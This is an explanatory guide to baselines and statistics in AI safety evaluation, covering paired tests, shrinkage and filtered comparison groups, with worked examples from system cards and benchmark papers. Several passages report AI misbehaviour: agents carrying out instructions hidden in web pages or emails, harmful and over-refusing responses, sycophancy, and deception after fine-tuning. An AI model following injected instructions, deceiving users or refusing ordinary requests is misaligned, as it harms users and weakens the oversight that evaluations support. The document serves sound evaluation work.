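Reflection AI tested Beam's resistance to prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI agent reads. Beam carried out the attacker's instructions in 3.1% of 949 simulated episodes. That rate is low compared with GPT-OSS-120B (32.5%) and Inkling 1T (43.4%), but high compared with Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (both 0%). It is also about ten times Beam's rate when its instructions included a short warning about such attacks (0.3%). Nemotron 3 Ultra had a rate of 1.2% but completed only 61% of its ordinary tasks. Reflection AI notes that Nemotron's low rate is partly due to not acting at all,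 so it is a misleading baseline for safety.

A comparison with other models can also hide a high absolute failure rate. Beam failed to refuse 35.4% of 398 high-risk biology requests, the second-lowest rate among 13 open-weight models. Ten of the others failed to refuse at least 64%. An evaluator with a 5% threshold would reject all 13. The test counts any substantive reply as a non-refusal, even an incorrect one, so 35.4% isn't a harmful response rate. Reflection AI rates Beam's biological-weapons risk as "Limited" partly because its capabilities are no greater than those of comparable open models. A dangerous model could meet that criterion if its peers were equally dangerous.

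Comparing a model with humans can lead to a third conclusion. Beam answered 48.5% of 200 laboratory biology questions correctly, which put it eighth of the 13 models. Its score was still well above 33%, which is itself higher than the median score for expert biologists. However, the experts answered only the questions that matched their expertise, while Beam answered all of them, so the scores come from different sets of questions. Even if the questions had been identical, the comparison would cover only written answers and wouldn't show that Beam could replace an expert in a laboratory.

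An evaluator with several baselines can usually find one that makes the model look good. Naming the main baseline before testing prevents this, and the evaluator can still report comparisons with the others.

### What must be held equal

A difference between two failure rates can be attributed to the models only if everything else about the tests was the same. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 illustrates several of the conditions:

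- Prompts. Anthropic had revised some of its tests and warns that older models' scores may therefore differ from those in earlier cards. Two earlier models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, have no score on one revised test because they had been withdrawn after a US export-control directive. An evaluator who can't rerun a baseline on the new prompts should leave it out.
- System prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request. Sonnet 5's harmful response rate was 3.35% without one and 0.80% with the prompt used on the claude.ai website.
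- Sampling settings, including how much the model reasons before it replies. Anthropic averages results with and without extended thinking for its Sonnet and Opus models, but reports Fable and Mythos models with thinking only.
- Tools and the software that runs them. Reflection AI ran every model in its own agent software and cautions that the results aren't comparable with published scores on the benchmarks it adapted.
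- Judge. The version and instructions should be the same for both models, although even an identical judge can make more errors on one model than on the other.
- Date. A company can update a hosted model or its filters without changing the name, so the evaluator should test both models in the same period.

Equal sampling settings can mean the same temperature for every model or the settings that each developer recommends. Reflection AI used recommended settings for its biology tests and a temperature of 1 for its main refusal tests. Recommended settings are better for comparing models as people use them, while identical settings are better for studying the effect of a change in training.

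### Baselines for finding unusual behaviour

Sometimes there is no correct rate to compare with. For example, a company may train its chatbot to avoid certain political topics, and people disagree about how a chatbot should handle those topics. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (Arbabi and Kerschbaum, 2026) proposes a framework that looks for such company-specific behaviour by measuring how far a model's answers differ from those of other models.

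The framework has three rules for choosing the baseline models. They should come from different providers, so that they are unlikely to share a policy. They should vary in architecture and training, so that one model family doesn't determine the result. They should also receive the same prompts under the same conditions as the target. The framework doesn't assume that the baselines are unbiased or correct. It excludes the target from the baseline group. It also excludes any model that serves as a judge, because judges may favour their own answers.

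Arbabi and Kerschbaum asked eight chatbots and hosted models 100 questions on topics sensitive in China. DeepSeek-R1, accessed through DeepSeek's own service, deviated significantly from the others. The same model hosted by Amazon did not, and neither version did on 100 questions about US politics. Comparing the two versions breaks the rule about different providers, but it is the most informative comparison in the study. They share a name and architecture, so the difference probably comes from something DeepSeek added to its own version, such as filters or further training.

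The result still depends on which models serve as baselines. Most were Western, and Arbabi and Kerschbaum acknowledge that Eastern baselines could have given a different result. Their significance test for judge scores resamples questions rather than models, so it can show that the target differs from these seven baselines on questions of this kind, but not that so large a difference is rare among models. If the target were just another member of the group, it would still have a one in eight chance of having the largest deviation of the eight models.

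One recommended check is to treat each baseline as the target in turn. If several also deviate significantly from the rest, the original result is unremarkable. The check also reveals any outlier among the baselines, which should perhaps be replaced. However, replacing baselines because of their measured behaviour filters the group and introduces another bias.

### Scores rescaled to reference models

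Some developers build the baseline into the score. To combine results from different benchmarks, Reflection AI rescales each one using two reference models:

rescaled score = (model's score − lower reference) / (upper reference − lower reference)

The lower reference scores 0 and the upper reference scores 1. Reflection AI replaced the upper reference with stronger models as development progressed. It warns that combined scores are directly comparable only when they use the same references.

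Suppose an invented Model A fails 10% of the time, the lower reference fails 20% of the time, and the upper reference fails 5% of the time. Model A's score is (10 − 20)/(5 − 20), or 0.67. If a model that fails 2% of the time replaces the upper reference, Model A's score drops to 0.56 even though its behaviour hasn't changed.

Replacing a reference doesn't change the order of the models on a single benchmark, as long as the upper reference is still better than the lower one. It can change their order in an average over several benchmarks, because a benchmark with a smaller gap between its references has more influence on the average. Suppose one model leads another by 4 points on a benchmark with a gap of 20 points, and trails by 6 points on a benchmark with a gap of 40. Dividing each difference by the gap gives a lead of 0.20 and a deficit of 0.15, so the first model is ahead overall. If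 a stronger upper reference widens the first gap to 30 points, the lead shrinks to 0.13 and the model falls behind.

Rescaling by a single baseline has a similar problem. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark of harmful side effects from fine-tuning, divides the rise in a model's rate of bad behaviour by the largest rise possible. One of its models, Gemma-4-31B, had a deception rate of 70.3% before fine-tuning. A 10-point rise from that rate scores 0.34, while the same rise from 5% scores 0.11. The benchmark also reports the raw differences, so readers can check how much of a score comes from the division.

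One solution is to freeze the references. *Scientist World* (2026), a benchmark of research tasks, fixes its reference models at publication and scores every later model against the same numbers. This keeps scores comparable over time, but the references become outdated.

The evaluator should also keep a model out of its own reference set. *Khmer PFGen-Bench* (2026) scores Khmer text against answers from reference models. Scoring models against their own answers raised their scores by up to 0.04 and changed eight places in a ranking of 19. Replacing all the reference answers from a model's own family lowered its score by about 0.03 to 0.05, compared with less than 0.01 for replacing another family's.

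### A paired comparison on 40 prompts

Suppose the invented Model A's predecessor received the same 40 harmful requests and failed on 9 of them, including 3 of the 4 on which Model A failed:

| | Predecessor fails | Predecessor doesn't fail |
|---|---|---|
| Model A fails | 3 | 1 |
| Model A doesn't fail | 6 | 30 |

The observed rates are 10% and 22.5%, a difference of 12.5 percentage points in Model A's favour. If the two models had received different prompts, the standard error of the difference would combine the two separate standard errors:

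√( 0.1 × 0.9/40 + 0.225 × 0.775/40 ) = 8.1 points

Because the prompts are the same, the evaluator can use the difference on each prompt instead. The 33 prompts on which the models had the same result contribute no difference. With b prompts on which only Model A fails and c on which only the predecessor fails,

SE = (1/n) · √( b + c − (c − b)²/n ) = √(7 − 25/40)/40 = 6.3 points

Pairing helps here because the models share failures. If they had the same totals but no failures in common, the paired standard error would be 8.8 points, slightly larger than the unpaired one.

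McNemar's test measures how easily chance could produce the split between b and c. If the two models were equally likely to fail, each of the seven prompts on which they differ would be like a fair coin toss. The probability that Model A fails on at most one of the seven would then be (1 + 7)/2⁷, or 0.0625. Doubling this to include equally lopsided results in the other direction gives an exact p-value of 0.125, above the conventional limit of 0.05.

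By contrast, the normal approximation gives an interval of 0.1 to 24.9 points (the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors), which just excludes zero. The exact test is more reliable here because the comparison depends on only seven prompts, those on which the two models' results differ. Even if all such prompts favour the same model, at least six are needed for the exact p-value to fall below 0.05.

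Reflection AI compares versions of Beam with a paired bootstrap, which resamples tasks and keeps both models' results on each task together, including any repeated attempts. The 95% interval for the difference between Model A and its predecessor is 0 to 25 points, which just includes zero. Unlike McNemar's test, the method can handle repeated responses and scores averaged over several benchmarks. Reflection AI notes that its intervals leave out systematic grading errors, uncertainty in the reference scores and variation between training runs. Variation between runs matters when an evaluator attributes a difference to a training method, because retraining with the same method could give a somewhat different model.

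### Overlapping intervals and equivalence

Two models' failure rates can differ significantly even when their published 95% intervals overlap, so readers who conclude from overlap that the models don't differ, as they often do, are applying too strict a test. If two independent rates have the same standard error, their intervals stop overlapping only when the rates are 3.9 standard errors apart. A test of the difference needs a gap of 2.8 standard errors, because the errors in the two rates partly cancel. Pairing usually lowers the required gap further.

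For example, suppose two more invented models receive the same 400 prompts. One fails on 40 and the other on 56, with 34 failures in common. Their Wilson intervals, 7.4% to 13.3% and 10.9% to 17.7%, overlap. But the models differ on 28 prompts, and only the second model fails on 22 of those, which gives an exact McNemar p-value of 0.004.

The opposite mistake is to treat "no significant difference" as evidence that two models are equal. If the true outcome probabilities matched the table for Model A and its predecessor, a test with 40 prompts would give a p-value below 0.05 only about 32% of the time. An evaluation this small would therefore miss most improvements or regressions of that size.

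Reflection AI ran a trial in which 20 people without scientific training tried to write a plan for reconstructing a pandemic virus, ten with help from Beam and ten with help from Kimi K3. Nine of the Beam group and eight of the Kimi group scored zero. Reflection AI acknowledges the trial was too small for statistical significance, but concludes that neither model gives novices material help. The Beam group's one success in ten is compatible with a true success rate from 1.8% to 40.4%. The trial also had no group working without AI, so it couldn't measure how much either model helped.

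To claim that two models are equivalent, the evaluator has to choose a margin δ, the largest difference that would be unimportant. The data support equivalence if the whole 90% interval for the difference lies between −δ and +δ. The interval is 90% because the evaluator runs two one-sided tests, one against each limit, each with a 5% error rate. For Model A and its predecessor, the 90% interval runs from 2.1 to 22.9 points, so the data don't support equivalence for any margin below 23 points, but they don't firmly establish a difference either.

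If the true rates are equal, the number of prompts that gives an 80% chance of success is roughly

n = 8.6 · D/δ²

where D is the share of prompts on which exactly one model fails. Suppose both models have a true failure rate of 10%. If seven in ten of each model's failures are shared, D is 6%. If the models receive separate sets of prompts, the same formula applies with D replaced by 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%:

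| Margin | Same prompts, most failures shared | Separate prompts for each model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | about 210 | about 620 each |
| 2 points | about 1,300 | about 3,900 each |
| 1 point | about 5,100 | about 15,400 each |

A developer who only wants to show that a new model isn't worse by more than the margin δ needs a single one-sided test and about 28% fewer prompts than an equivalence test requires. For either claim, the margin has to be small compared with the failure rate. A margin of 5 percentage points is of little use for models that fail 1% of the time, because a model that failed five times as often would still count as equivalent.

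### The tables in Anthropic's system cards

The card for Sonnet 5 contains rates for Opus 4.8 and four other models as well. Anthropic tested harmful and benign requests across 16 policy areas and seven languages. The table below gives the results with harmless response rates converted to harmful ones:

| Model | Harmful, no system prompt | Harmful, claude.ai | Over-refusal, no system prompt | Over-refusal, claude.ai |
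|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 3.35% ± 0.15 | 0.80% ± 0.07 | 0.59% ± 0.05 | 1.54% ± 0.10 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 2.29% ± 0.13 | 1.71% ± 0.11 | 0.40% ± 0.05 | 0.99% ± 0.08 |
| Opus 4.8 | 2.54% ± 0.13 | 1.21% ± 0.09 | 0.35% ± 0.04 | 0.55% ± 0.06 |
| Fable 5 | 3.06% ± 0.21 | 1.49% ± 0.14 | 0.01% ± 0.01 | 0.49% ± 0.07 |
| Mythos 5 | 2.91% ± 0.20 | not available | 0.03% ± 0.02 | not available |
| Mythos Preview | 4.14% ± 0.24 | not available | 0.01% ± 0.01 | not available |

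The main baseline is Sonnet 5's predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, and the other baselines are also Anthropic models. The tables can therefore show a regression, but not whether Sonnet 5 is unusual compared with other developers' models. They also don't include a version without safety training, although Anthropic has one and used it in Sonnet 5's biological tests.

Anthropic doesn't report the number of prompts behind these tables or define the ± figures. If responses are independent, the first column implies about 55,000 responses for Sonnet 5 and 26,000 for Fable 5 if the figures are 95% margins, or about 14,000 and 7,000 if they are single standard errors. Sonnet 5 was run both with and without extended thinking, which could explain why its count is about twice Fable 5's.

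Without results for each prompt, readers can't do a paired test. They can still combine the two margins by squaring them, adding them and taking the square root, which usually overstates the uncertainty when the prompts are the same. The differences without a system prompt are then, in percentage points:

| Comparison | Difference | 95% margin if ± is a 95% margin | 95% margin if ± is a standard error |
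|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 4.6, harmful | 1.06 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| Sonnet 5 and Fable 5, harmful | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6, harmful | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 4.6, over-refusal | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The finding that Sonnet 5 has a higher harmful response rate than its predecessor is well supported. Anthropic describes the increase as roughly a percentage point, driven mainly by advice on illegal drugs that sometimes included specific doses. In relative terms, harmful responses rose by 46%. Whether the smaller differences between Sonnet 5 and Fable 5 and between Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 are well supported depends on what ± means. If it is a 95% margin, the intervals for Sonnet 5 and Fable 5 overlap, even though the difference between their rates is larger than the margin of error for that difference. That comparison also mixes two thinking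 settings, so it wouldn't isolate a difference between the models.

Related prompts could widen all of these margins. If every prompt appeared in all seven languages and its versions always failed together, the margins would be 2.6 times as large, unless Anthropic's figures already allow for this. With margins that wide, the increase in harmful responses would still be statistically significant under either meaning of ±, though only just if ± is a standard error. The increase in over-refusal would be borderline at best.

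With the claude.ai system prompt, the comparison reverses, and Sonnet 5 gives harmful responses less than half as often as Sonnet 4.6. It also refuses more harmless requests (1.54% against 0.99%). Anthropic tested Sonnet 5 with a near-final version of that model's claude.ai prompt. If Sonnet 4.6 had a different prompt, the test compares two products, and part of the difference may come from the prompts.

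The child-safety results come from smaller tests. In conversations of several turns without a system prompt, Sonnet 5 behaved inappropriately in 12% (± 3) and Sonnet 4.6 in 8% (± 3), which Anthropic describes as within the margin of error. Even if ± is a 95% margin, the difference could be from −0.2 to 8.2 points. The result is therefore compatible with both no change and a doubling of the failure rate, and doesn't show that the two models are equally safe without a system prompt. On claude.ai, Sonnet 5's rate was 4% (± 2) against 15% (± 4) for Sonnet 4.6, an improvement that holds under either meaning of ±.

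Several child-safety rates of exactly 0% or 100% have no margin of error, and Fable 5's over-refusal rate on claude.ai is 0.12% ± 0.15, an interval that extends below zero. Both are signs that the margins come from the normal approximation. Reporting Wilson intervals and the number of prompts would fix this, and reporting the number of prompts on which only one of the two models failed would allow a paired test.

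### Comparing a shrunken rate with its own average

Shrinkage pulls each model's estimated failure rate toward the group average, so its remaining distance from that average is a poor measure of how unusual the model is.

In this invented example, Model A's observed rate is 5 percentage points above the population average, but its shrunken rate is only 2.5 points above. For the model with 1 failure in 10, the shrunken rate is 1 point above the average, so testing a model on fewer prompts would make it look more typical. Shrinkage also narrows differences between models. It halves the gap between Model A and its predecessor, whose shrunken rates are 7.5% and 13.75%.

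Checking whether the average lies inside the shrunken interval has the same flaw. Model A's credible interval of 2.8% to 14.2% contains 5%, but the calculation assumed that Model A came from a population centred on 5%, so the interval can't be an independent test of that assumption.

The evaluator should use the raw count instead, and leave Model A out when calculating the average. A model with a true failure rate of exactly 5% would fail at least 4 of 40 trials about 13.8% of the time, so the count is weak evidence that Model A is worse than average. To judge whether Model A is unusual, the evaluator also has to allow for differences in models' true failure rates. About 19% of models drawn from the invented population would show 4 or more failures, so Model A's result is not unusual.

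An evaluator who accepts the population as a prior can still use the posterior to estimate how likely Model A is to be worse than average. The probability that its failure rate is above 5% was 41% before the test and is 80% after 4 failures in 40.

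## When a filtered peer group biases the comparison

A comparison group often includes only models that met some condition. A developer may compare its model only with others that passed a safety test, a leaderboard may list only models above a capability level, and a published table usually covers only released models. The average failure rate of such a filtered group can differ from the average for all models of the same kind, and this difference can bias any comparison or shrinkage estimate that uses the group's average.

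### Safer peers and flattering scores

Suppose that models follow the invented Beta(2, 38) population and that each model receives 40 harmful requests. An evaluator keeps only the models with at most 2 failures as peers:

| Group | Share of models | Average recorded rate | Average true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peers (0 to 2 failures) | 68% | 2.3% | 3.7% |
| Excluded models (3 or more) | 32% | 10.8% | 7.9% |
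| All models | 100% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

The peers are safer than the average model, because a model with a low true rate is more likely to pass. But the filter also favours models whose recorded rates are below their true rates by chance. A model with a true rate of 10% has a 22% chance of passing, and when it does, its recorded rate is 5% or lower.

If the evaluator tested the same peers on 40 fresh requests, their average failure rate would rise from 2.3% to about 3.7%, and about one in five would fail the filter. The excluded models' average would fall from 10.8% to about 7.9%. This is regression to the mean. The averages shift, even though the models' behaviour hasn't changed, because luck in the first test helped determine which group each model was in.

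For any filter on the failure count, the shrinkage formula shows how much of the peers' advantage is real:

true advantage = [n/(κ + n)] × recorded advantage

With 40 prompts per model (n = 40) and κ = 40, half of the peers' recorded advantage of 2.7 percentage points is real and the rest is luck. With 400 prompts per model and the same κ, 91% of the recorded advantage would be real.

The invented Model A's observed failure rate of 10% is 4.3 times the peers' recorded average, 2.7 times their true average and twice the population average. Model A also has more failures than any peer, but only because the filter removed every other model with three or more failures. If the peers were tested on new requests, about one in ten would have at least four failures.

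### The effect on shrinkage

The same filter makes Model A look better when the evaluator uses the peers for shrinkage. Suppose the filtered prior has a mean of 2% and a κ of 100. Model A's shrunken rate is then (2 + 4)/(100 + 40), or 4.3%, compared with 7.5% from the full population. The 95% credible interval runs from 1.6% to 8.2%, which excludes the observed rate of 10%.

A prior fitted to the peers' own counts can be worse. Of the 20 invented reference models used earlier, 13 had at most 2 failures, and their recorded rates averaged 2.1%. Because the filter removed all the high counts, the remaining ones vary less than they would from sampling noise alone, so the method of moments gives an infinite κ.

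| Prior | Mean | κ | Model A's shrunken rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full population | 5% | 40 | 7.5% |
| Peers' true rates | 3.7% | 65 | 6.1% |
| Illustrative filtered prior | 2% | 100 | 4.3% |
| Fitted to the 13 peers' counts | 2.1% | infinite | 2.1% |

Even if the evaluator knew the peers' true failure rates, those rates would be the wrong prior for Model A. Its four failures would have excluded it from the peer group, so the evaluator already knows that it differs from the peers.

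### The winner's curse on leaderboards

Reporting only the best score on a leaderboard is the strictest filter of this kind. The leader is usually both good and lucky, so its score tends to overstate its ability. This is called the winner's curse, a term from auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth. On a leaderboard of failure rates, the lowest published rate would tend to be too low.

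Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the size of the effect on 14 benchmarks of coding, customer service, instruction following and response quality. Their method repeats the competition on random samples of the benchmark's own tasks:

1. Draw m of the N tasks at random, with replacement, keeping all the models' results on each task together.
2. Rank the models on this sample and find the leader.
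3. Subtract the leader's score on the full benchmark from its score on the sample.
4. Average this difference over thousands of samples and multiply by √(m/N), because a smaller sample is noisier than the full benchmark.

The result estimates how much the leader's published score is overstated. The samples contain fewer tasks than the benchmark because a full-sized sample would give too much weight to chance gaps between nearly equal models.

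The corrections ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points and exceeded one point on seven of the benchmarks. The two largest, 3.86 and 3.07 points, were on sets of 50 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks with 173 entries, the correction lowered the two tied leaders' scores from 79.2% to 78.3%. The top score on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than the 0.9-point correction.

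Xu and colleagues checked the method by splitting each benchmark's tasks into random halves 200 times. They ranked the models on one half and rescored them on the other. On average across the benchmarks, the leader's score on the first half differed from its score on the second by 2.38 points before correction and 0.73 points after. Because these rankings used only half the tasks, the winner's curse was about 1.4 times as large as on the full benchmarks.

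The correction is least reliable on the smallest sets, where evaluators need it most, and the average hides this. On one of the 50-task benchmarks, the leader's error was 7.8 points and the correction removed 4.6 of them. On the other, the error was 4.4 points and the correction subtracted 5.9, which was too much.

In a simulation based on SWE-bench Verified, where the true scores were known, Xu and colleagues also compared their method with three alternatives:

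| Correction to the leader's score | Average overstatement left | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 points | 1.97 points |
| Smaller samples of tasks (their method) | 0.21 points | 1.55 points |
| Ordinary bootstrap | 0.46 points | 1.62 points |
| Beta-binomial shrinkage | 1.10 points | 1.75 points |
| Repeated splitting into halves | 0.06 points | 1.64 points |

Shrinkage removed only 22% of the overstatement. In the invented population, shrinking each peer's rate with the Beta(2, 38) prior corrects the group's average completely, from 2.3% to 3.7%, because that prior is exactly right. The 173 entries probably vary so widely in ability that the fitted prior barely changes any of their estimates, while the leaders are close enough that which one comes first depends on luck. Shrinkage reliably corrects for selection only if the prior describes the models near the top as well as the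 whole group.

### Capability cutoffs

Evaluators often compare a model only with others above some capability level. This changes the peers' average failure rate only if capability and failure rate are related. If the relation is roughly linear and capability roughly follows a bell curve, keeping the more capable half of the models shifts the average by

r × 0.80 × σ

where r is the correlation between capability and failure rate, and σ is the standard deviation of the true failure rates. In the invented population σ is 3.4 points, so a correlation of 0.8 in either direction would shift the 5% average by 2.2 points and a correlation of 0.1 by 0.3 points.

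The size of r depends on the behaviour. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured it for benchmarks that researchers were using as evidence of safety. They combined 12 capability benchmarks into one score for each model, using the weighted combination along which the models differed most. They then calculated rank correlations between that score and the safety benchmarks across chat models, with every safety score arranged so that higher meant safer:

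| Safety benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| ETHICS (recognising moral considerations) | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions) | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench (quality of conversation) | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval (discrimination in decisions) | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs (stereotypes) | 28.5% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions (social bias) | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI (harmful conduct in text games) | −49.9% |
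| Sycophancy (repeating the user's preferred answer) | −66.8% |

A capability cutoff would therefore have raised the peers' average score on ETHICS and lowered it on sycophancy. Ren and colleagues mainly worried that developers could present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety, which they call safetywashing. They suggest that tests of moral knowledge may track capability more closely than tests of behaviour do, but they caution against assuming this without measuring the correlation.

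These figures come from at most 26 chat models, all now old, and newer results are weaker. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures AI agents' tendency toward dangerous behaviour in areas such as cybersecurity, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and ratings on LMArena, a site where users vote for the better of two responses. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most capable and least safe models, while Claude 4 Sonnet was safer than most other highly rated models.

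The correlation can also depend on which models are in the sample. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) reports a correlation between capability and its misalignment measure of −0.45 for an original group of 21 models, +0.07 for 19 models added later, and −0.16 for all 40. An evaluator would have expected a capability cutoff to matter a good deal after measuring only the original group, but hardly at all after measuring only the later one.

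These results don't establish that the relation disappeared in newer models, because with groups this small, a gap as large as the one between −0.45 and +0.07 would arise by chance about one time in ten. The interval for the pooled correlation also still includes −0.44, which the researchers had predicted it would exclude. The same audit found a correlation of +0.34 between capability and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), with an interval from 0.03 to 0.60. A cutoff could therefore be nearly harmless for one behaviour but misleading for another in the same models.

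A cutoff can also remove the reference models that are most informative about a new model. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests a way to predict how well new models will do on hard tasks from how they solve easy ones. A judge model compares two correct solutions to the same task and predicts which came from the more capable model. The method then uses seven or eight older models of known capability to convert these choices into a capability estimate.

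The researchers repeated the predictions with only the stronger or only the weaker of the older models. Removing the stronger models reduced accuracy substantially more than removing the weaker ones. They suggest that strong reference models matter because new models often outperform most of the reference group. Similarly, a safety filter removes the reference models with high failure rates, which are most similar to a dangerous new model. The experiment supports this analogy only indirectly, since it used very few reference models and tested predictions of capability, not failure rates.

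The same study shows what can happen when the reference group lacks a whole type of model. For early 2025, the reference models came from late 2024 and included no reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The average squared error in predicted mathematical capability was 6.20 for the five new reasoning models and 0.24 for the three other new models. All five reasoning models were more capable than predicted. Using older releases as references had the same effect as filtering out reasoning models, although no one had chosen to exclude them.

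### Release, popularity and Berkson's paradox

A filter that depends on two traits can create a relation between them. Suppose there are 100 invented models, half of them capable and half of them safe, with no relation between the two traits. Developers release a model if it is capable, safe or both, and abandon it if it is neither:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Capable | 25 released | 25 released |
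| Less capable | 25 released | 25 abandoned |

Among the released models, half of the capable ones are safe, compared with all of the less capable ones. The filter has changed the correlation between capability and safety from zero to −0.5. A reader who saw only released models might conclude that making a model more capable makes it less safe. This is Berkson's paradox, which the statistician Joseph Berkson described in hospital patients in 1946.

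The filter also distorts comparisons of failure rates. If safe models fail 2% of the time and unsafe ones 8%, the average failure rate is 5% for all 100 models but 4% for the released ones. Among less capable models, the average is 5% before the filter and 2% after it. A new, less capable model that fails 5% of the time would look bad compared with its released peers, even though it is average for less capable models before the filter.

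Popularity can filter models in the same way, because users may adopt a model for its ability or its reliability but seldom adopt one that lacks both. Real filters are less strict than this one, so the false correlation would usually be weaker. A trade-off among popular models is therefore poor evidence of a trade-off in models generally, unless the researchers can also examine some unpopular ones.

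### Prompts that an older model failed

Evaluators also filter prompts. To make a test harder, they may keep only those on which an existing model failed, and then use them to compare that model with its successor.

Suppose an evaluator sends 400 harmful requests to an older model and builds a new test from the 40 on which it fails. The older model's recorded failure rate on this test is 100%, because the evaluator kept only the requests it failed. As in an earlier example, suppose also that two in every eleven requests draw a harmful answer 55% of the time and the rest never do. An exact copy of the older model would then fail on about 22 of the 40, so it would seem 45 percentage points safer than the original.

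Collecting new responses from the older model removes this error, because it too would now fail on about 22 of the 40 requests. The comparison is still biased against the older model if the successor has different weaknesses. Suppose the successor also fails on 10% of such requests overall, but the requests it tends to fail on are unrelated to the older model's. It would fail on about 4 of the 40, compared with 22 for the older model. The evaluator kept requests that expose the older model's real weaknesses and didn't search for the successor's in the same way.

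OpenAI built its set of hard conversations around its existing models' weak spots. The set is useful for checking whether a new model fixes those known problems, but a lower failure rate on it doesn't show that the new model is safer overall. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* has a milder version of this problem. It measures capability on the tasks that at least one of the three strongest older models got wrong, which should make those three look somewhat weaker than they are.

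### When a filter does no harm

A filter unrelated to the behaviour doesn't bias the average failure rate. For example, keeping only models whose names begin with a letter from A to M makes the group smaller but shouldn't change its expected average. For a filter such as capability, the evaluator needs evidence that there is no relation, and a correlation near zero in a small group isn't enough. The correlation of +0.07 from 19 models is compatible with an underlying correlation anywhere from about −0.4 to +0.5.

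A filter is also appropriate if the question concerns only the models that pass it. A company choosing between released models doesn't need to know how abandoned ones behaved. An evaluator who wants to know whether a highly capable model is unusual for its capability level should compare it only with other highly capable models.

Even when only the filtered group matters, the scores used to select its models can't also be used to estimate their average failure rate. A customer who considers only models with at most 2 failures in 40 should expect an average failure rate of 3.7% from them, not the recorded 2.3%.

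### Repairs and their limits

The most dependable fix is to use the original scores only to choose the peers, then test those peers again on new prompts of the same kind. This removes the effect of luck in the original scores but not the real difference between the peers and models in general, so the result still describes only the filtered group. An evaluator who can't run new tests, for example because the peers are no longer available, can use half of the existing prompts to choose the peers and the other half for the comparison, though this makes both the filter and the average noisier.

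For shrinkage, the evaluator should keep the excluded models in the prior. With all 20 invented reference models included, Model A's shrunken rate returns to 7.5%. The evaluator can easily restore the excluded models if they did the filtering themselves, but cannot if a developer never published the bad results.

If the excluded models' counts are missing but the cutoff is known, the evaluator can model the selection. Let P(k) be the probability of k failures under a given m and κ, as in the marginal likelihood. The probability of seeing k failures in a model that passed the filter is

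P(k) / [P(0) + P(1) + P(2)]

The evaluator then finds the m and κ that make the peers' counts most probable. For the 13 invented peers, the best fit has a mean of 3.1% and a κ of about 144. This mean is closer to the population mean than the recorded 2.1% but still far from it. The counts contain very little information about the missing models. The peers' counts are only 1.4 times as probable under the best fit as under a population whose failure rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%.

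Knowing how many models the filter excluded helps a great deal. If the evaluator knows that seven of the 20 had three or more failures, each of the seven contributes a factor of 1 − P(0) − P(1) − P(2) to the likelihood. The best fit then has a mean of about 5.5% and a κ of about 25, and Model A's shrunken rate is about 8.3%. Anyone who publishes a filtered comparison should therefore state the cutoff and how many models it excluded, even if those models' individual results are confidential.

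Reweighting works when every kind of model had some chance of passing the filter. Suppose a population has ten large models and ten small ones, and we have results for nine of the large ones and three of the small ones. If the large models have an average failure rate of 3% and the small ones 7%, the plain average of the 12 results is 4%. Counting each large model 10/9 times and each small one 10/3 times gives 5%, the correct average for all 20. The uneven weights reduce the effective sample size from 12 models to nine.

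Reweighting assumes that the missing small models resemble the three with results. If developers withheld results because the results were bad, the weighted average is still too low. Reweighting also can't restore a group that the filter removed entirely, such as the 25 abandoned models in the Berkson example, because no member is left to weight.

Filtered prompts are easier to reweight because the evaluator controls which ones to keep. In the example with 400 requests, the evaluator could keep all 40 that the older model failed and a random 40 of the other 360, counting each of the random 40 nine times. This would estimate both models' failure rates on the original 400. Each failure by the successor on one of the random 40 would add 2.25 percentage points to its estimated rate, so the estimate is noisy unless the random sample is large.

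When none of these repairs settles the question, the evaluator can report the result with and without the filter. For the invented Model A, this would be "shrunken rate 7.5% using all 20 reference models, 2.1% using the 13 with at most 2 failures". Readers can then see that the lower figure depends on the choice of peers, though not which figure is right. If the excluded results are unavailable, the evaluator should report Model A's own count and interval, which don't depend on the peers.
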